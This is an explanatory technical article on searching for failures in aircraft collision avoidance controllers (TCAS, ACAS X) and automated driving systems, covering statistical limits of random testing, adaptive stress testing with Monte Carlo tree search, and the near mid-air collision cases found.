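# Searching for failures in automated driving and aircraft collision avoidance controllers

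## Why these controllers are safety-critical and why random testing is not enough

An aircraft collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one is about to come too close, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or turn. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within set conditions, without a human driver. Each has a controller, or policy, which is the rule or program that maps what the system perceives to an action or an advisory. A wrong output can kill people within seconds. But these controllers fail so rarely that engineers learn little about the failures by running the system and waiting for one.

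Since about 2010, researchers have developed another kind of test, called adversarial state search, in which an algorithm chooses the starting situation or the behaviour of the surrounding traffic to cause a simulated collision. The controller being tested is called the system under test. The state describes the simulated situation at one moment, including positions, speeds, headings and the controller's internal memory.

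### Seconds to act

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart, the last of which is the onboard collision avoidance system. First, airspace designers and flight planners separate traffic in advance, such as by assigning odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even altitudes to westbound ones. Air traffic control then separates individual aircraft by radio, and near airports without a control tower, pilots look out for one another. The onboard system matters when the first two layers have failed, and it is most active in the final minute before a collision. The pilot needs part of that minute to react and part to climb or descend.

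A car leaves far less time. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second, and a hard stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about two seconds and 14 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the software has less than half a second to detect the person and begin braking. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that at Levels 4 and 5 of the driving automation scale from the engineering body SAE International, the system performs the full driving task with no handover to a human.

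### How TCAS and ACAS X choose an advisory

Large aircraft have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. The US required it after two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. TCAS first gives the pilot a traffic alert to help them spot the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to manoeuvre, such as descending at 1,500 feet a minute or faster. All RAs are vertical because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than sideways.

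The logic rests on straight lines and rules. Katz and colleagues set out a simplified version:

1. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft at constant velocity. If the time to the closest point and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it alerts.
2. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot and then a constant vertical acceleration, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation.
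3. Within that direction it projects each available advisory in the same way, and issues the weakest one that gives the required separation.

In the worked example, the required separation is 400 feet and the chosen direction is down. Limiting or stopping the climb would leave too little separation, so the system advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. A stronger advisory, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, remains available. The real system has many more rules, such as when to reverse an advisory or withhold one because the other aircraft's track is too uncertain.

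In simulation studies cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut collision risk roughly eightfold when one aircraft carried it, and 62-fold when both carried it and both crews responded. Its weakness is that its projections, and therefore its advisories, can be wrong when people don't behave as its rules assume. Katz and colleagues count this among the factors in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed air traffic control against its TCAS advisory. Denser traffic has also brought more nuisance alerts, but the rules are hard to amend because a small change to one threshold can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

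ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, replaces the rules in TCAS with a table that lists the expected cost of each possible advisory in each state. The system issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The family consists of ACAS Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for rotorcraft.

To compute those costs, the designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the vertical version of ACAS X, the state consists of the altitude difference, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft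 lose horizontal separation. Using that time in place of all other horizontal information keeps the table small enough to compute. The other aircraft's acceleration is random with an average of zero, and the pilot's delay is also random. The model assigns a large cost to a collision and a small cost to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The calculation runs backwards from the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is plain. One step earlier, the cost of an advisory *a* in a state *s* is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what may follow, given the best choice next time:

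Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the next advisories a′. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision has a cost of 1 and an advisory a cost of 0.01. If the chance of collision is 20% with no advisory and 5% with a climb advisory, the expected costs are 0.20 and 0.06, so the table selects the climb. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, the expected costs are 0.005 and 0.011, so the table selects no advisory. The same calculation therefore determines both when to alert and what to advise. Repeating it for every state, working backward in time, fills the table before any aircraft uses it.

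Sensors are noisy, so the exact state is uncertain in flight. The tracking software supplies a set of weighted candidate states, and ACAS X averages the table's costs over them before choosing an advisory. It also adds costs during flight, for example to discourage descending close to the ground. When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb". A large added cost then stops the other from choosing a conflicting advisory.

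The table is optimal only for the model used to compute it. That model assumes that pilots accelerate at random around zero, which real pilots do not, and its grid of discrete states only approximates continuous flight. The optimisation also leaves out the tracker, the added costs and the coordination messages. In some states a collision is imminent and neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it, so the lowest-cost choice is to give no advisory. A search free to pick any starting state could begin in one of these and report a collision every time, so a useful search needs limits on what it may choose.

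### How a driving system chooses a manoeuvre

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the ego vehicle, which is the one the system under test drives, and low-level control converts these into steering, throttle and braking. An error in one stage can cause errors in the next. If perception reports a cyclist as a parked object, prediction will assume the cyclist stays still, and even a planner that works perfectly will drive into the cyclist's path. Other designs train one neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, so engineers have no intermediate object list to inspect.

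Two aircraft collision avoidance systems can exchange a message, but an automated car, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, has no access to other road users' intentions and has to infer them from movement, context and the rules of the road. Drivers and pedestrians also infer what the car will do and react to it. A realistic test therefore has to run in closed loop, so that the controller's actions change the situation it meets next. An open-loop test checks outputs one at a time, so it cannot show how a small steering error can grow into a large one.

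Closed-loop tests need simulated people who react to the ego vehicle, and Rahmani and colleagues find that common simulators model these reactions poorly. These simulators typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car stays on its recorded course even when the ego vehicle brakes in front of it, so a resulting crash may be due more to the recording than to the controller.

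### What failure-free operation can prove

The obvious alternative to simulation is to operate the system and count failures. Suppose that each trial (a mile, a flight hour, an encounter) fails independently with the same probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record this long would still turn up one time in twenty:

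(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound becomes p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million trials, an operator needs three million trials without a failure.

For airliners, demonstrating safety through flight hours alone is impractical. Katz and colleagues put the mid-air collision rate for jet transport at about one per 650 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from a collision-free record would take three times as many hours, or 1.95 billion. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would have to fly for 26 years without a collision. The collision over Washington, D.C., in January 2025 ended a run of nine years without one. Even assuming today's traffic throughout, those nine years come to 675 million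 hours, enough to support only the claim that collisions are rarer than one in 225 million hours. That record also reflects airspace design and air traffic control as well as collision avoidance. Most flights never need the collision avoidance system, so a year without a collision is weak evidence about that system in particular.

The argument that random testing is not enough is better known for cars than for aircraft. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human record, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

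The benchmark has hardly changed in ten years. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, projects a US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate no higher than that requires about 273 million miles without a death. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an early NHTSA figure of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles, though first-half rates can be lower than full-year rates, as they were in 2025. If one death occurs, the test can continue, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the distance required at the 2025 rate rises to about 430 million miles.

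How long this driving takes depends on fleet size. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google was testing 55 vehicles. An operator with 2,500 cars, driving at the pace they assumed, would finish in six months. Less serious failures need far less driving. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without either would be enough to bound those rates. But even a large fleet can't supply this evidence before it is on the road. The bound also applies to the software that drove the miles, so a substantial update weakens it. And a clean record of the minimum length shows only that the system is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

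Simulated trials cost little and harm no one, but the same formula determines how many are needed. In aviation the usual failure event is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one NMAC in ten is thought to end in contact. Engineers draw encounters at random from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft fly near each other, learned from radar data. Katz and colleagues observe that if the chance of an NMAC is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. By the rule of three, three billion encounters without an NMAC would be enough for an upper bound of one in a billion. By Kalra and Paddock's precision formula, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 96 billion encounters. Nearly all of that computing time is spent on encounters without a failure,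 so the engineer sees hardly any failures to learn from.

### What a search may vary and what it looks for

A search concentrates its simulations on situations close to failure. Before running one, somebody has to decide what the algorithm may change, what counts as a failure, and which failure is worth finding. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides a common notation. A disturbance is anything that changes the situation and that the controller does not choose, such as another pilot's turn, a pedestrian's step, a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator *f* takes a sequence of disturbances **x** and returns a sequence of states. A failure is any sequence of states that breaks the safety requirement ψ. Some searches hold the disturbances fixed and vary the starting state, for example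 the initial distance between the aircraft and their climb rates.

If another pilot can do one of five things each second for 40 seconds, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences. That is too many to test them all, so the search needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For collisions, this is often the miss distance, the smallest separation during the run. A run that misses by 600 feet is a better place to continue searching from than one that misses by 3,000 feet, but the two would look the same if the only result recorded were "no collision".

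Engineers usually write the requirement in a formal language, which removes ambiguity and lets a computer score each run. For aircraft, the requirement is that horizontal separation must never be below 500 feet while vertical separation is below 100 feet. Meeting it depends on what both aircraft do, just as a car's requirement not to hit pedestrians depends partly on what the pedestrians do, so a controller can violate the requirement without making a mistake. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that crash, but it is the easiest one for an unconstrained search to find.

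What the search returns therefore depends on its goal:

- *Any failure.* The search stops at the first sequence that breaks the requirement. This is enough to show that the requirement does not hold in the simulator, and it may well return the swerving car.
- *The worst failure.* The search goes on to the sequence that breaks the requirement by the widest margin, for instance the most direct hit. Severity is no guide to frequency, and the result may be a freak event.
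- *The most likely failure.* Among the sequences that end in failure, the search looks for the one with the highest probability p(**x**) under a model of the disturbances. Adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning, has this goal.

The most likely failure is usually the most useful to a developer because passengers are most likely to encounter it. Searching for it also takes the most work to set up. Someone has to supply the probabilities, from recorded data or expert judgement, and a mistake in them changes which failure ranks as most likely. If the model makes sudden turns too rare, the search will miss failures that begin with one. Some driving studies add rules instead of probabilities, and Corso and colleagues mention one that penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic law.

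Probability also separates safety problems from security problems. Ordinary sensor noise includes rounded altitude reports and drifting bearing estimates, and engineers can measure how often these errors occur and how large they are. Someone who broadcasts position reports for an aircraft that does not exist, or feeds a car false satellite signals, chooses the input deliberately. How often that happens depends on motive, skill and access, and models fitted to radar tracks or road data do not include it. The remedies also differ. Better manoeuvring does little against an invented aircraft, so the defence is to authenticate signals and check sensors against one another. In aviation, a collision avoidance system may use the positions that other aircraft broadcast only after confirming them by interrogating the sender's transponder, which would hinder such an attack. In adversarial state search,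 the adversary is the algorithm, and the situations it constructs are supposed to be ones that could arise without anyone meaning harm.

### Sampling, falsification and formal verification compared

Falsification means looking for one case that breaks a safety requirement, and the searches described above are forms of it. Random sampling and formal verification serve different purposes. Formal verification means proving that no case within a stated model breaks the requirement.

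| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A simulator, and a model of how often each situation occurs | An estimate of the failure rate, or an upper bound of 3/n after n clean runs | How the rarest failures happen, since few or none appear |
| Falsification | A simulator, and usually a measure of how close a run came to failure | That a failure exists, with the sequence that produces it | How often failures occur, and whether any exist when the search finds none |
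| Formal verification | A mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings | That no case in the model breaks the requirement; with some methods, a counterexample when one does | Everything the model omits or simplifies |

Only formal verification can show that a system has no failures, but it scales poorly. Lee and colleagues explain that some techniques check every state and path of a model, while others have a computer construct a mathematical proof. Because these techniques consider every possibility, they are hard to apply to large systems, and in practice engineers verify simplified models or parts of the system. A proof about a simplified aircraft applies to the real one only as far as the simplification holds. A failed attempt at automated theorem proving is also inconclusive, since the requirement may be true even if the program can't prove it.

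Sampling and falsification can treat the system under test as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so they can run on the complete software. The drawback appears when they find no failures. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in the system then grows with further sampling. For random sampling, this growth can be calculated, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate shrinks as n grows. The bound does not apply to a directed search, which does not draw cases as often as they occur in the world. Ten thousand runs without a failure may mean that the controller is sound or that the algorithm searched in the wrong place. An empty result deserves more weight if the search has already found failures in similar controllers, but this is a judgement about the tool and does not provide a failure rate.

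Falsification methods tend to settle on a single kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes the same criticism of searches for the most likely or most severe failure. A developer who fixes the failure has to search again to find out whether it was the main danger or one of many. Both papers use methods that estimate the whole distribution of failures. One of these is importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gives them less weight to recover the true rate.

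## Stress testing ACAS X for near mid-air collisions

Adaptive stress testing (AST) began as a way to examine ACAS X while it was still a prototype. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was developing the system, gave copies to a validation team that included researchers from NASA, universities and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) reported the first searches for near mid-air collisions (NMACs). A later article by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, which appeared in 2018 and in a journal in 2020, describes the method in general form and reports the two experiments from 2015 alongside newer ones.

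Random simulation had shown that ACAS X did well on average. In 1.5 million simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft, the chance of an NMAC was 0.28% of what it would have been with no collision avoidance system. The developers wanted to understand the NMACs that still occurred. Earlier stress tests of TCAS had varied a few parameters of a head-on encounter, perhaps its speeds and angles. Such tests can find NMACs only in encounters that those parameters can describe, and they give little idea of how likely each one is.

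### The objective and the reward

The disturbances in AST follow a probability model. At each time step *t* the simulator is in some state s_t, and the disturbance x_t has a probability density p(x_t | s_t), which is high for ordinary behaviour and low for unusual behaviour. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, so the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of the densities. The objective is then:

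maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), subject to the final state s_T being a failure

Reinforcement learning can solve problems of this shape. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions raise the total. Since rewards add up while likelihoods multiply, the team used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The reward has three parts:

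- At every step before the end, the search receives log p(x_t | s_t), the log-likelihood of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus, R_E.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance.

All failing sequences earn the same bonus, so the total reward ranks them by likelihood alone, as the objective requires. A failing sequence must also score higher than harmless ones, which are usually far more likely. It does so only if the gap between bonus and penalty, R_E + d, is larger than the harmless sequence's advantage in log-likelihood. If the bonus is too small, the search returns a flight with no NMAC. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) makes it a design rule that even a very unlikely failure must score higher than any run without one.

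Lee and colleagues' published derivation is less rigorous. It replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of likelihoods but leaves the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. This substitution is guaranteed to preserve the best sequence only when the gap is large enough.

The first version of the reward gave zero for an NMAC and minus infinity for a run without one. Every run without an NMAC therefore got the same score, so the search was random sampling until it found an NMAC by chance. The team replaced minus infinity with a penalty based on the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Once a run ends in an NMAC, a closer pass doesn't increase the reward, so the rest of the search looks for a more likely NMAC.

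The tester has to set the bonus, and a suitable value depends on the units of the miss distance and on how many steps contribute a log-likelihood. A value that works in one simulator may therefore be too small in another. NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress integration*, a worked example that applies NASA's AST software, AdaStress, to a simulated pump, uses a bonus of 200.

### A worked example

In an example encounter with four steps, another aircraft departs from its expected vertical movement at each step by a random amount x, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The log-density of x is −x²/2 minus a constant of about 0.92. Every four-step sequence includes that constant four times, so it doesn't affect how the sequences' likelihoods compare.

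Suppose that two sequences cause a collision. In one, the aircraft swerves by 4 standard deviations in a single step and otherwise flies as expected. In the other, it drifts by 1.5 standard deviations in each of the four steps. Their log-likelihoods, without the constant, are:

- swerve: −4²/2 = −8
- drift: 4 × (−1.5²/2) = −4.5

The difference in log-density is 3.5, so the drift is e^3.5, or about 33, times as likely as the swerve, and the search ranks it higher. The drift has the larger total departure, at 6 standard deviations against 4. But the log-density falls with the square of each departure, so the swerve's one large departure lowers it more than the drift's several moderate ones.

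Now add a calm sequence with no departures, in which the aircraft miss each other by 1 unit of distance.

| Sequence | Log-likelihood | Outcome | Total reward, bonus of 0 | Total reward, bonus of 5 | Total reward, bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | Miss by 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Drift | −4.5 | Collision | −4.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Swerve | −8 | Collision | −8 | −3 | 2 |

With no bonus, the calm sequence scores best, even though it isn't a failure. With a bonus of 5, the drift scores best but the swerve still scores below the calm sequence, so a search that had found the swerve but not yet the drift would report no collision. With any bonus above 7, both collisions score above the calm sequence.

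### Searching a sealed program

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program. The team could start it, advance it one step at a time and read its advisories, but could not see or set its internal memory. That memory affects later advisories, so two situations with identical aircraft positions may lead to different outcomes. The team also could not save the program mid-encounter and return to that point, which most tree searches need to do.

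Lee and colleagues solved both problems with pseudorandom seeds. A computer generates pseudorandom numbers with a formula, and the seed is the starting number that determines all the rest. Before each step, the search gives the simulator a seed, which the simulator uses to draw the pilots' next commands from the encounter model. The simulator then returns the likelihood of that draw, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance. The seeds are the search's actions, and the list of seeds used so far replaces the hidden state. The search can return to the situation 12 seconds into an encounter by resetting the simulator and replaying the first 12 seeds.

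Replaying a simulation from its seeds works only if every random element depends on them. Otherwise, the replay would diverge from the original. With seeds, nobody has to collect the internal state of a large simulator whose many modules each keep their own memory, and a developer who receives the list of seeds can replay the failure exactly. NASA still uses this method in its AdaStress package for black-box simulators. The package also supports "gray-box" simulators, where the search can see the random variables and sample them directly.

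However, a seed's number is unrelated to the disturbance it produces, so seeds 1,001 and 1,002 may give a gentle left turn and a steep climb. The search therefore cannot slightly tighten a promising turn; it can only reuse seeds that worked well and try new ones. New seeds also sample disturbances according to their probabilities, so extreme ones are rare. Under a normal distribution, a departure of more than 4 standard deviations in a given direction occurs about once in 32,000 draws. A seed-based search is therefore better suited to finding failures that build up from moderately unusual commands than failures that need a single extreme one.

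### One iteration of the tree search

To choose among seeds, the team adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method known for its success in computer Go. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a seed it has tried at a certain point in the encounter. For every branch it stores the number of visits and the average reward collected from there to the end of the run. One iteration simulates one encounter from beginning to end:

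1. The program resets the simulator to the initial state, which is the root of the tree.
2. It decides whether to try a new seed at this point. It does so only if the number of seeds already tried there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to the point. This rule is called progressive widening.
3. If no new seed is due, it picks the existing seed with the highest value of Q + 100 × √(ln N / n). Here Q is the seed's average reward, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and the second term is an exploration bonus for seeds with few trials.
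4. It advances the simulator by one second with the chosen seed, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree. It adds that point.
5. From there it picks seeds at random until an NMAC occurs or the encounter reaches 50 steps. This stage is called a rollout.
6. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages for the branches it used. If the total is the highest so far, it saves the complete list of seeds.

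Progressive widening is necessary because the number of possible seeds is practically unlimited. If the program drew a new seed every time, it would never revisit a promising one, and each average would come from a single run. With the team's settings, a point visited 100 times can have about 25 seeds, and one visited 2,000 times can have about 320.

The exploration bonus makes the program less likely to settle on one seed too early. Suppose the root has had 100 visits, and one seed has an average reward of −900 over 20 trials while another has −950 over three. Their exploration bonuses are 48 and 124, so their scores are −852 and −826. The program picks the second seed despite its worse average, because three trials are too few to estimate that average reliably. The second seed's bonus shrinks as its trials accumulate, and the program stops picking it unless its average improves.

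Many of the seeds in the best run usually come from the rollout, which the tree does not record, so the program saves the best list of seeds separately and returns it at the end.

This kind of search converges on the best sequence if given unlimited iterations, but a few thousand iterations do not guarantee that result. Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a local optimum, a sequence that is better than similar sequences but not the best overall. They also argue that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other. This bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. It also applies only to individual sequences, and many less likely sequences can together make up most of the risk.

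### The simulated encounters

The team tested Run 13 of ACAS Xa, a development version, and equipped every simulated aircraft with it. For two-aircraft encounters, they used Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, which draws on radar data from the whole US airspace. One part of the model describes the positions of the two aircraft at their closest approach, and another describes how pilots' commands change over time. The team drew 100 starting states using a procedure that favours encounters likely to lead to an NMAC. For each starting state, the search varied only the pilots' commands for speed, climb or descent, and turning.

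The pilots always complied with advisories, responding to the first one after five seconds and to any change after three. During the first delay they continued with what the search had chosen, and during later delays they continued to follow the previous advisory. Once a pilot was responding, the search could still control that aircraft's turns and speed changes, but not its climb or descent.

The delays use up much of the time available. ACAS X typically issues an advisory 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. A pilot in level flight who receives a climb advisory of 1,500 feet per minute waits five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*. The aircraft needs about three more seconds to reach the advised rate, and it takes about ten and a half seconds from the advisory to gain 100 feet.

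The simulated sensors had no noise, although Lee and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that standard safety evaluations include sensor noise and altimeter error. Leaving these out makes the findings easier to interpret, because no NMAC can result from a false reading, but it kept the search from finding failures that begin with one. The search also could not find failures in which a crew ignores the advisory altogether, as one did at Überlingen.

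For three-aircraft encounters, the team used a "star" arrangement, in which the aircraft start equally spaced on a circle and head for its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds. The simulator draws their speeds, altitudes and vertical rates uniformly at random from set ranges, so the starting states do not reflect how often such encounters occur.

| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
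|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Encounter model from radar data | Star arrangement |
| Encounters searched | 100 | 100 |
| Iterations | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum length | 50 steps of one second | 50 steps of one second |
| Encounters in which the search found an NMAC | 18 | 25 |

In the 2015 paper, the program chooses the best seed for the first second and then searches again from the next, whereas the later article describes a single search over the whole encounter. The find rates and example encounters are the same in both, so 2,000 may be the number of iterations per decision rather than per encounter.

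### Find rates and failure rates

The 18% find rate means that the search found a sequence of pilot commands ending in an NMAC for 18 of 100 dangerous starting states, not that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters. When Lincoln Laboratory drew nearly six million encounters at random from the same encounter model, a later version of ACAS Xa had an NMAC in about 1.7 of every 10,000, according to figures that Lee and colleagues reproduce. The find rate is about a thousand times higher. The comparison is rough because the software and test conditions differed, but it shows how much a search's find rate can differ from the natural frequency of failures. The rate of 1.7 in 10,000 is also per close encounter, not per flight.

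The other 82 encounters are inconclusive, since an NMAC may have been impossible from those starting states or the search may have missed it. The find rate also depends on which 100 starting states the team drew, and its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 27%. The results do not show that ACAS X performs worse with three aircraft than with two, because the starting states and the number of iterations also changed.

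The team compared the tree search with random sampling from the same simulator. Each method had the same computing time on a laptop, up to about 2,500 seconds, and returned the best run it found. Over 100 two-aircraft encounters, the tree search found more NMACs as the time budget grew. Random sampling found none at any budget. Both methods drew new disturbances from the same distribution, so the tree search's advantage came from returning to promising partial encounters and continuing from there. However, random sampling is a weak baseline. The experiment did not include importance sampling or a general-purpose optimiser, so it does not show how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

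### Why a density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each example encounter, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density measures how concentrated probability is around a value, so this figure does not mean that the encounter has a chance of about one in 200 million billion. Any exact sequence of continuous quantities has probability zero. Finding the chance of an NMAC would require integrating the density over all the sequences that lead to one.

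The size of a density also depends on the units. In the worked example, the density of the drift is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. If the same departures are expressed in a unit one-sixtieth the size, such as feet per minute instead of feet per second, each of the four densities becomes 60 times smaller. Their product becomes 13 million times smaller, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹, although the aircraft's motion and the probability of the collision haven't changed.

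The ratio of two densities is still meaningful when the encounters have the same starting state and length, because the units cancel, as in the comparison of the swerve and the drift. The 2015 paper therefore calls the density a "likelihood metric", a relative measure.

Densities are not a reliable way to compare how common different kinds of encounter are. One three-aircraft NMAC has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, about 100 billion times that of the two-aircraft example. This doesn't mean it is 100 billion times as common, because the density covers only what happens after the encounter starts. It leaves out how rarely three aircraft converge on one point.

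When two runs differ in length, the choice of units can change which failure the search ranks as more likely. A run stops when an NMAC occurs, so the likelihood of a run that ends at 36 seconds is a product of fewer densities than that of a run that ends at 48 seconds. Whether the extra factors raise or lower the product depends partly on the units. For cars, Koren and colleagues describe a variant that scores each disturbance by its distance from the average, so a step of average behaviour adds no penalty.

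### How two aircraft came too close

The team sorted the NMACs into groups by hand. Most had several causes, so the groups overlap. The team later automated this step in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) by training decision trees on simulated ACAS X encounters. These trees split encounters using logical statements about how each one develops over time, whereas an ordinary decision tree uses a threshold on a single number. Each group therefore comes with a rule that an engineer can read.

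Several NMACs began with an advisory that was reasonable when ACAS X issued it but wrong by the time the pilot acted on it. In the encounter with a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, aircraft 1 was above aircraft 2 and received an advisory to climb. The aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so aircraft 1 was below aircraft 2 when its pilot began to climb towards it. ACAS X reversed and strengthened both advisories, but the pilots followed the old ones for another three seconds before responding. The NMAC came 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft's turns towards each other also contributed by shortening the time available, as did aircraft 1's two changes in vertical movement before the first advisory.

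The model used to compute the ACAS X table includes random delays and accelerations, whereas the search looks for the commands that do the most harm in those five seconds.

**Fast turns with high vertical rates.** In another encounter the aircraft crossed in a similar way, but aircraft 2 was also turning at about 1.5 times the standard rate and aircraft 1 was descending fast. ACAS X must estimate the other aircraft's motion from successive measurements of distance, bearing and altitude, and a hard turn makes earlier measurements a poor guide. A turn towards the other aircraft can also make the time until they lose horizontal separation fall much faster than one second per second. That time is the only horizontal information in the ACAS X table. The two aircraft were almost head-on by their closest point, and ACAS X had not attempted a reversal. The NMAC occurred at 48 seconds. Lee and colleagues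 consider the combination of a fast turn and a fast descent very unlikely in real operations.

In some NMACs, the pilot manoeuvred against the advisory before complying, for example by descending for five seconds after being told to climb. This happens because, until the response delay ends, the simulated pilot flies whatever the encounter model and the search provide, as if no advisory existed. Real pilots rarely manoeuvre against an advisory, so this behaviour is probably more common in the simulator than in real flight. ACAS X still resolved most encounters in which it occurred, and an NMAC usually required a very aggressive manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

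**Sudden late manoeuvres.** Two aircraft approach in level flight at different altitudes, and one accelerates vertically towards the other just as they are about to pass. With a five-second delay and limits on how hard an aircraft can climb or descend, no advisory given after the manoeuvre starts can take effect in time. This resembles the oncoming car that swerves at the last moment, and shows that a probability model does not remove all such cases from the results. The simulator again makes them too likely, because it leaves out the effect of traffic alerts. In practice, ACAS X gives pilots a traffic alert well before the first advisory, and a pilot who knows about the other aircraft is less likely to climb into it.

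The developers could have reduced the last kind of NMAC by making ACAS X intervene before any manoeuvre begins, but it would then also issue advisories in the far more common encounters where both aircraft stay level and pass safely. Lee and colleagues judged the manoeuvre too rare to justify the additional alerts. A search can reveal such a trade-off, but settling it requires realistic frequencies, which the density does not provide.

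### How three aircraft came too close

With three aircraft, the search again found crossings during the delay, manoeuvres against the advisory and sudden late manoeuvres, and the third aircraft usually made them worse. It found no NMACs caused by fast turns. The team attributes this to the star arrangement, so the result is not evidence of how ACAS X handles turns when three aircraft meet.

Some NMACs happened because an aircraft had too little room to maneuver. In one, aircraft 1 was flying between an aircraft below it and another closing in from above. ACAS X advised it to climb across the upper aircraft's path instead of staying in the middle, and an NMAC followed at 39 seconds. In 2015 the team called this test somewhat unfair, and the later article says it is unclear whether a satisfactory resolution existed. A later form of AST addresses that doubt by running two collision avoidance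 systems on the same encounter and searching for encounters that only one system resolves.

The clearest fault in ACAS X itself was in how it coordinated three aircraft. The onboard systems coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages that determine which aircraft passes above and which below. With three aircraft, one is normally assigned to pass above both others and one to pass below both. The third receives conflicting instructions, one not to climb and the other not to descend, so it stays level while the others pass above and below it.

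The pairwise choices can also form a circle, in which aircraft 1 is to pass above aircraft 2, aircraft 2 above aircraft 3, and aircraft 3 above aircraft 1. Each choice works for its own pair, but no three altitudes satisfy them all. Every aircraft then receives conflicting messages and behaves like the aircraft in the middle. In the NMACs that the search found, ACAS X issued all three aircraft a "multi-threat" advisory to fly the same climb rate. The pilots complied, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation as they kept closing horizontally. In the team's example, the NMAC occurred at 38 seconds. The 2015 paper calls this a coordination deadlock.

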